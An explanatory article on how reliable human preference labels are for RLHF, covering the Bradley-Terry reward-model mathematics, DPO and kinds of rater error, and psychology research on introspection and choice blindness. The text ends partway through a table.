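# How reliable human self-reports of preference are as a training signal

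## What is a preference label, and how is a model trained on it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A developer shows people two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and adjusts the system to give more answers like the ones people chose. Developers use the method mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The training can follow only the preferences people report, and psychologists have gathered evidence for decades that such reports can be wrong.

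In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. At this stage it continues text rather than acting as an assistant. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, a model given a quiz question may continue with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers that people wrote. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact nobody can write down the one correct answer. Comparing answers is easier. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that people can say which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one themselves.

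### From a click to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this held as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater (a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation) preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference label, which goes into the training data.

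GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more hedged, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. The label also does not record how much better the answer seemed, though many rating screens ask. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater had to favor one answer. Other screens use five points and allow a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

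Next the developer fits a reward model, usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. A prompt and an answer go in and a score $r$ comes out. To get from choices to scores the developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

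Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which describes how closely choices follow the difference in scores. At $\beta = 0$ the rater might as well toss a coin. At a very large $\beta$ the rater almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of choosing the better answer, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Other values of $\beta$ shift these figures:

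| Score gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

Some of the percentages appear twice. A gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ both give 62%, because only the product of $\beta$ and the gap enters the formula. Define new scores $r' = \beta r$ and $\beta$ disappears:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big) = \sigma(r'_A - r'_B)$$

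So if $\beta$ is the same for every rater and prompt, no number of labels can distinguish careless raters judging large differences from careful raters judging small ones. Statisticians call $\beta$ unidentifiable for this reason. The usual formula omits it, which amounts to setting it to 1. $\beta$ matters when it differs between raters or prompts.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary too, since adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the gaps between them. This occasionally causes practical problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed reward-model scores with rewards from an automatic checker of mathematics answers, and had to divide the scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale.

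Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and training minimizes the total. A label pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to that choice, so a mistaken label on an easy pair has much more effect than a correct one. For example, if the Ramaphosa answer already scores 3 points above the Zuma answer, a label choosing the Ramaphosa answer pushes with a strength of 0.05. If the rater had hit the wrong button, the strength would have been 0.95, about twenty times as much.

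### Training against the scores

The developer now has the language model write answers to many prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model toward answers that score higher. Raters need play no part in this step. Because the reward model only approximates their judgment, the language model can drift into answers that score well and that no rater would like, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training maximises

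$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. When $\tau$ is small, this can turn a weak preference into a near certainty in the model's behaviour. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, then at $\tau = 1$ the trained model favours the higher-scoring one 73 to 27, the same ratio in which raters would choose it. At $\tau = 0.1$ the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, although raters would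 still choose the other answer more than a quarter of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the best model multiplies starting probabilities by $e^{r/\tau}$, then the two models' probabilities reveal the score:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

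The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each label in terms of the language model, and training raises that probability directly. (Papers on DPO usually write $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, which is $\tau$ here. That $\beta$ is not the rater's rationality parameter.) DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and depends on the same raters, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of what raters' judgments are supposed to contribute, extends nearly all of its argument to DPO.

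### Choices, ratings, reasons and rules

The most common kind of report used in training is a choice between two answers, which is also the easiest for the rater to give. The choice can still be unreliable if the rater has no preference but must pick an answer, or if something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared on the left, decides it.

A rating scores one answer by itself, say 4 out of 5. Raters have to judge the answer against a standard in their heads, so one rater may give it a 4 and another a 3. The same rater may also score it lower after reading several excellent answers. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data.

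Some datasets also include raters' stated reasons. HelpSteer3, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains about 40,500 labelled comparisons with written feedback from people. *RRC* (2026) used that feedback to train generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also uses human critiques as a signal alongside the choice. A stated reason can be wrong even when the choice is right. For example, the PRISM rater might have liked the Ramaphosa answer for its length but written that it was more accurate. Even though the answer was more accurate, that would not be why the rater chose it, and a reward model trained on the stated reason would learn something about accuracy that the rater's behaviour did not support.

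A stated general rule, such as "be honest even when the truth is unwelcome", describes what someone wants across many cases, without comparing two particular answers. The constitutions and model specifications that AI companies publish consist largely of such rules, as do the instructions companies give to raters. People may sincerely endorse a rule and not follow it. Someone who agrees with the honesty rule may still pick the more flattering of two answers, and no one can tell from the data whether the rule or the choice was the mistake.

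### Kinds of error

Random error has no consistent direction. If ten people guess the length of a table by eye, some guess high and some low, and the average lands near the truth. Systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction every time. If the same ten people use a tape measure missing its first two centimetres, every reading is two centimetres too long, and the average would be too, even with ten thousand readings.

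Combining labels reduces raters' independent errors but can amplify the errors they share. Suppose each of eleven raters independently has a 70% chance of picking the answer that is really preferable. Their majority vote is then right 92% of the time. If a shared bias, perhaps toward confident-sounding answers, lowers each rater's chance to 45% on some class of prompts, the majority is right only 37% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. A reward model does some averaging of this sort even when each pair has a single label, because it fits one set of parameters to thousands of labels on similar pairs.

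The Bradley–Terry formula models random error with $\beta$. (A common alternative is a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label records the reverse of the rater's actual preference.) The formula does not model bias, so if all raters give extra credit to long answers merely for being long, the fitted score will include a bonus for length, and nothing in the fit will indicate a problem.

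Reliability is how far a person gives the same answer each time they are asked the same question, and validity is how far the answer measures what it is taken to measure. If a man tells his doctor at every visit that he exercises three times a week, his answer is reliable. If his gym's entry log shows one visit a week, the answer is not a valid measure of how much he exercises, though it may be a fair measure of how much he intends to. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may label consistently, so a test that only repeats the question will not reveal that they are judging different things.

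### Where human labels enter training in 2026

Some training after pretraining no longer relies on human labels. For mathematics, programming and many agentic tasks, developers now reward a model when a program confirms its result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Mellum2's developers used only such rewards in reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their data had an automatic check, so they could do without a reward model and its noise. Other developers have replaced human raters with AI feedback, in which a model compares answers under a written constitution. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that this produces comparisons at a scale human raters could not match.

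That leaves questions without a checkable answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which reply is kinder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) acknowledges that synthetic data based on specifications and constitutions is growing, but finds that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Company documents partly support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a constitution, and mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and data that the company and its vendors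 create, but doesn't mention preference labels. Both summaries follow a European Union template that doesn't ask about such labels, so the omission is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI uses them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it.

Developers who publish their recipes give more detail. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage within a longer course of reinforcement learning. The data for that stage come from HelpSteer3, votes on Arena (a public site where visitors compare models' answers) and synthetic safety examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no newly collected human labels. Its final stage takes 75,815 prompts from an older preference dataset, ignores the human choices, and gets every reward from an existing open reward model. Any human judgments that shaped that reward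 model, including mistaken ones, still influence the new model indirectly.

### What the usual practice assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues set out three assumptions behind the usual way of training on preference labels: that the rater has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that averaging recovers it when raters disagree. If the rater has no view and gives what survey researchers call a non-attitude, there is no real score gap to estimate, but the fitting procedure will return one anyway. If the rater has a view but reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend, the label is reliable but not valid. Averaging works only if the errors are random and the raters want roughly the same thing. If half of them like blunt replies and half like gentle ones, the average score does not describe what either group prefers.

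Ghafouri and colleagues still accept these assumptions as a reasonable approximation when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. The question about the South African president surely does, but a request for advice on whether to leave a marriage probably does not. Developers are most likely to need raters for prompts like the marriage question, because no program can check the answer.

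## Can people report why they prefer something?

A rater who compares two replies about leaving a marriage can nearly always say why they prefer one, perhaps because it was kinder or less preachy. Psychologists have disagreed about how reliable such reasons are since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people arrive at them much as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly cause such a preference.

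### Mental contents and mental causes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their own minds. A woman choosing a sofa knows what she is looking at, how she feels about it and what she plans to spend, while an observer would have to guess. But on their account she cannot observe the mental process that produced her liking, so she cannot observe what caused it. If someone asks why she likes the sofa, she looks for a plausible cause, usually using theories that most people around her share. Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes were absent.

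An explanation like this is often right, because common theories about what people like are often right. It goes wrong when the real cause is one nobody would think of. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some of them had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. They all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

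The best-known evidence in the 1977 paper is a study in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People tended to choose pairs further to the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody offered position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

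Those shares amount to only about 21 people choosing the rightmost pair and 6 the leftmost, but a companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns found the same bias. Later results are mixed. Nakajima and colleagues found that shoppers in Japanese supermarkets favoured the right, but they also cite a Californian study in which shoppers favoured the middle row, and another in which people favoured the right only when hurried. So there is no reason to expect AI raters to favour the right. Nisbett and Wilson's argument requires only that position influenced their participants' choices and that none of them reported it.

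### Objections to the stocking study

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), think the shoppers may have been right that they chose on quality. People usually look along a row from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the new one unless it is worse, they will end up with the rightmost of several identical pairs. Someone who follows this rule is judging quality, because position affects only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. The rule can't describe all the shoppers, since 60% of them didn't choose the rightmost pair, but it may describe many.

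*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself, but that researchers have treated the causes of that process as the target. It also says they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. On this view, a shopper's wrong answer about position may show bad reasoning, but it does not discredit introspection.

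Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that the findings do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which people in an experiment can infer how they are expected to behave. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

These objections support the honesty of the shoppers' answers more than their usefulness. If Newell and Shanks are right, "better quality" was an honest description of the rule the shoppers used. But the stockings did not differ in quality, and rearranging them would have changed which pair people chose. A trainer asks for reasons to learn which features of an answer would have to change for the rater to choose differently. An explanation that leaves out position does not tell the trainer this, even if it describes the decision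 process accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson also argued that a person's correct explanation counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has merely heard the situation described. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and judged her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected each judgment.

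Participants' reports about intelligence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation was −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outsiders who had never seen the file did just as well on intelligence and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common theories, which are accurate for intelligence. Newell and Shanks reply that in later studies people predicted their own responses better than outsiders could.

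### Reports about features in plain view

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested the question on a much larger scale in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, with five studies and 1,144 people after exclusions. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or a film's plot and dialogue. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which discouraged them from clicking through. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it.

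Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had counted, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". Morris and colleagues compared these reports with weights that they estimated from the choices. In the fullest model, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

$$V = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_9 a_9$$

Each $a$ is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each $w$ is how much the chooser cares about that attribute. Suppose only size and kitchen matter, with weights of 0.75 and 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 on both, and Home B scores 0.3 on size and 1 on kitchen. A is worth 0.475 and B 0.425, so the chooser should take A. Someone who gave both attributes a weight of 1 would get 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, and take B.

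The models allowed for that shortcut and two others: deciding by a single attribute, and considering which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption led those researchers to misjudge how much people know about their own choices.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
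|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correctly reported their whole method of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Mean correlation for outside observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

The correlations for homes are high. About half of the home choosers relied on one attribute and only had to name it, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly. The correlation for films is much weaker, at 0.57, which means that the reported weights account for about a third of the variation in the fitted ones. People had more trouble describing how they had combined the attributes. Fewer than half got their full set of shortcuts right, although only 17% would have done so by guessing.

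In the remaining two studies, each observer saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made, tried to work out that person's weights and method, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The original choosers had reported their own weights and method more accurately, even without a bonus. This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because the observers saw the actual choices, not just a description of the situation. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race or other demographic respects were no more accurate than the rest.

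Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but they admit that the choosers could have drawn on other private knowledge. For example, someone may know from experience that she hates small homes and infer that size must have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson would have called such knowledge mental content, which they had allowed sometimes gives people an advantage over observers. Which explanation is right matters little to a trainer, as long as the report is accurate.

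Specialists had expected a much weaker correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the same scientists predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly what happened.

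Individual accuracy varies widely around these averages, from near-perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including self-reported insight, predicted who would be accurate. To find raters who report accurately, a developer would therefore have to compare each rater's stated weights with that rater's choices, rather than ask raters how well they know themselves.

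### How both results can hold

Morris and colleagues showed choosers every attribute and then asked about those attributes. They shuffled the order of the attributes and the two options so that position would not distort the fitted weights, but did not ask choosers whether position had affected them. A person with a strong habit of picking the left-hand home could have reported the nine weights well without knowing about the habit.

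In the stocking study, by contrast, the pairs did not differ in any attribute, so people's choices had to depend on something else. Nisbett and Wilson called such influences the mechanics of judgment. Besides position, they include the order of presentation, contrast with whatever came just before, and many cases of anchoring, in which an earlier number or example pulls a later estimate toward it. People overlook these influences because they seem like absurd reasons for liking anything.

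A rater's choices can depend both on reasons she can report and on influences she doesn't notice. Suppose she correctly says that she chooses based on accuracy and clarity, but she also unknowingly adds 0.5 points to whichever answer is on the right. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, she picks the right-hand answer 62% of the time when the two are equally good. If one answer is 3 points better, she picks it 97% of the time when it is on the right and 92% when it is on the left. Her stated reason explains nearly all of her preference when one answer is much better and none of it when the two are equally good, but she would probably give that reason just as readily in both cases.

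The two papers do conflict over outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson expected observers to do as well in general as the people themselves, which now looks wrong when the attributes are listed. It is less clear how far the newer result extends to AI answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people may find an attribute's influence harder to report when no table lists the attribute, and a rater comparing two replies about a marriage has no table. The film figure is perhaps a better guide than the home figures, since raters judge things more like "quality of the dialogue" than square footage. Even the film figure may overstate how well raters can report their reasons, because the film choosers had each quality named and scored for them.

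### Guided interviews

Better questioning might help people report more. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested this with 30 students who repeatedly chose between photographs of two faces. They used a trick from earlier experiments, in which the researcher secretly swaps the photograph a person chose for the one they rejected. After most of the swaps, the researcher handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the others, the photograph stayed face down for 17 to 45 minutes while an interviewer took the student back through the choice, asking what they had looked at first, what happened next and how the decision had come about, but never why they had made it. Students noticed 80% of the swaps after the long interview and 33% after the ordinary question.

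Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that the right kind of help can give them access to that process. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because noticing a swap does not show that the student's account of the decision was correct. The experiment did not check those accounts against anything shown to have influenced the choice. The interviewer also kept asking the students to picture the faces again, and remembering a face well makes it easier to spot the wrong one. The interviewer knew which photographs were false, although the transcripts were checked for hints. The method is also far too slow for labelling. At 17 minutes each, interviews for the 40,500 comparisons in HelpSteer3 would take nearly 11,500 hours.

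### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people why they prefer something can also change what they prefer. Timothy Wilson, co-author of the 1977 paper, tested this with Lisle and other colleagues in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They had 43 female students rate five posters and then take one home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous. Before the ratings, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans.

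Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. Both groups liked their chosen posters about equally at the time, but when a researcher telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied. The measure of satisfaction included whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it.

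Wilson and colleagues attribute this to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. The students came up with about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while their reasons about the paintings were more evenly split. They then seem to have adopted the attitude their reasons implied, before returning to their usual taste over the following weeks. The study is small, and the difference in choices is about seven people. The effect also appeared mainly among students with little art training. Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would arise with something like a can opener, where the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones.

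A close match between a rater's reason and choice doesn't necessarily mean the label is good. In the poster study, the attitude implied by a student's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings, yet the students who gave reasons were the less satisfied group a few weeks later. Recording the choice before asking for the reason at least prevents the reason from changing the choice. For factual questions the opposite order may be better, because a rater who has to justify preferring the answer that names Jacob Zuma might check who the president is. Satisfaction a few weeks later is a sensible standard for a poster, and perhaps for the tone or humour of an AI answer, but not for its factual accuracy.

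### Which stated reasons a trainer can use

The evidence is strongest for people's reports of how much visible features matter to them in general. If a rater says that accuracy usually matters far more to her than length, that is useful, and the developer can check it by fitting weights for both to her choices. Morris and colleagues tested summaries like this, each covering 100 choices, but not explanations of single choices, which make up most of the written feedback in preference datasets. There is therefore less evidence that raters are right when they say "I chose this one because it was more accurate" than when they say "I care most about accuracy".

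Raters can be wrong even when they cite a visible feature as the reason for a preference, because their overall impression can affect how they judge that feature. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the cold version found these features irritating and said they had lowered their opinion of him, when the influence ran the other way. A rater who dislikes an answer's manner could likewise mark it down for clarity and then give clarity as her reason for disliking it.

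Raters' denials that something influenced them are of almost no use. A rater who says she ignored which answer came first may be wrong, like the shoppers who dismissed the idea that the table's layout had affected them. Admissions of influence are not much more reliable. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a film, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. A developer can test whether position matters by showing the same pair of answers to some raters in one order and to others in the reverse order. If an answer wins more often in one position than in the other, position is affecting the labels, even if the raters believe otherwise.

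## What does it show when people defend a choice they did not make?

Petitmengin and colleagues took their method of swapping photographs from an experiment published in 2005. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position had influenced shoppers as a group, but they could not prove that any one shopper's reason was false. Swapping the options makes that possible. If a man chooses a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman, and says he chose her for her dark hair, his reason must be false because the woman he chose was blonde.

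### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two cards, and the participant pointed at the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On six of the 15 trials, the participant picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at it.

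On three of those six trials, the experimenter gave the participant the wrong card. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each visible card, and slid that copy across while covering the original with a sleeve. The face was out of sight for about two seconds.

Two people saw how the trick worked and were excluded, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants gave some sign of noticing 46 of the swaps, or 13%, at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the false photographs. Even on the most generous count, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but even then, with two faces that looked little alike, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

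Independent judges then compared what people had said about false and genuine choices. The two sets of explanations were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. Some explanations of false choices mentioned features that only the false photograph had. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the false photograph was not smiling. Many were too general to assign to either face.

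The card trick shows that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a stated reason is true. Johansson and colleagues, who named the effect choice blindness, noted that on a radical reading it also casts suspicion on ordinary explanations, because nothing in people's manner distinguished these from explanations of choices they hadn't made. That reading goes too far, because the similar manner doesn't show that most ordinary explanations are false. The people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, whom nobody had tricked, gave fairly accurate accounts of what mattered to them.

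### How often people notice

Later experiments produced very different rates. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) moved the task to a computer and had students in Singapore type their explanations. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) altered ratings instead of choices. People scored how sympathetic a face looked from 1 to 10, then had to justify a score three points away from their own. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used colour photographs in one experiment and black-and-white faces in another.

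| What the researchers changed | Source | Changes reported at once |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face, on cards | Johansson and colleagues | 13% |
| Choice of face, on a screen | Taya and colleagues | 17% |
| Rating of a face | Sagana and colleagues | 41% |
| Choice of colour photograph | Grassi and colleagues | 56% |
| Choice of face, on a screen | Grassi and colleagues | 60% |

Two of these experiments swapped faces on a screen, and people reported swaps more than three times as often in one as in the other. Repetition probably explains some of the difference. Participants had eight chances to notice in the later experiment and five in the earlier one, and people who catch one swap start looking for more. Only 2 of the 32 people in Singapore reported the first swap they saw. In the colour-photograph experiment, 10 of 41 did, still far below that experiment's overall rate. Grassi and colleagues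 also made people look at the picture for five seconds before speaking.

The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one. (This is a share of people, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.) Many participants argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

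People detect changes to their choices more often with some materials than with others. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which adults caught nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. They infer that people notice more when a choice matters to them. However, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect in the young people it covers.

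### Noticing without saying so

All these rates are based on what people reported, but a person may notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi and colleagues designed their experiments to detect this. In the first, 41 people went through 30 pairs of colour photographs, eight of them with a swap. They reported 185 of the 328 swaps immediately. The researchers then explained the trick, showed them all 30 pairs on a sheet, and asked them to mark the swapped ones. Participants correctly marked 115 of the 138 unreported swaps, or 83%, and wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average.

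Most participants who reported only some of the swaps said they had kept quiet about the others because they at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who reported none, nine had assumed the false photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons to fit them. One participant exclaimed "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway.

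Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported them.

This seriously challenges the original interpretation, but the challenge is much stronger for the photographs than for the faces. In the second experiment, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces, as in 2005, and afterwards identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps (29%). They also marked more pairs wrongly. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all unreported swaps, but 115 of the 135 cases behind that estimate come from the photographs.

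Also, the photograph task asked people to guess which picture others had rated higher in a photography contest, not which one they liked. Someone who goes along with the other picture has given up a guess, which is easier than giving up a preference.

Marking a pair on the sheet does not prove that a participant noticed the swap when it happened. She might remember explaining the picture of the harbour, see on the sheet that she prefers the picture of the forest, and work out that there must have been a swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The pupil data are also hard to interpret. In the face experiment, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported at the time nor identified later. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch they never became aware of. Grassi and colleagues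 think the second explanation unlikely.

Johansson and colleagues have evidence against the idea that participants knew about the swaps all along. In 2005 they described the trick to people who had shown no suspicion, as if it were a future experiment, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. Many were astonished to learn what had happened.

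Some people miss the swap, and others notice it but say nothing, in proportions that vary with the materials. In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), participants received hints about how competent the experimenter was. They reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have checked more carefully, or they may have felt freer to blame the experimenter for what they had already seen. Either way, people who trust the procedure are less likely to object when it goes wrong.

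### Whether a false choice changes later ones

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, then went through all the pairs again without swaps. People chose the same face again 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the right card, but 57% of the time when the experimenter had swapped it. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice 44% of the time, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally rejected.

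These people made nearly the same choices twice when nobody interfered (93%), but they still missed most of the swaps. Missing a swap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person had no preference to begin with.

The 44% figure needs more caution than the 57% figure. People probably miss swaps most often on the pairs they care least about, and they would have been more likely to change their minds about those pairs anyway. The 57% figure avoids this problem because it covers all swaps, noticed or not, and the experimenters chose at random which pairs to swap.

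Taya and colleagues raised a different objection. Participants in the 2013 experiment rated both faces right after explaining each choice, always starting with the one they supposedly preferred, and that order might have skewed the ratings and everything that followed. A second experiment in the same paper largely answers this objection. It left out the ratings, and people still repeated their choice less often after a swap (62%) than after an ordinary trial (83%), though the gap was smaller than in the first experiment. Another group looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and repeated their original choice 78% of the time. Looking at a face for longer may therefore explain part of the change, but probably not all of it.

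Taya and colleagues avoided the problem of order by having people rate every face separately, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. They measured how far each person's rating of the chosen face exceeded that of the rejected one, in standard deviations of that person's ratings:

| | Six minutes later | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, gave no reason | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
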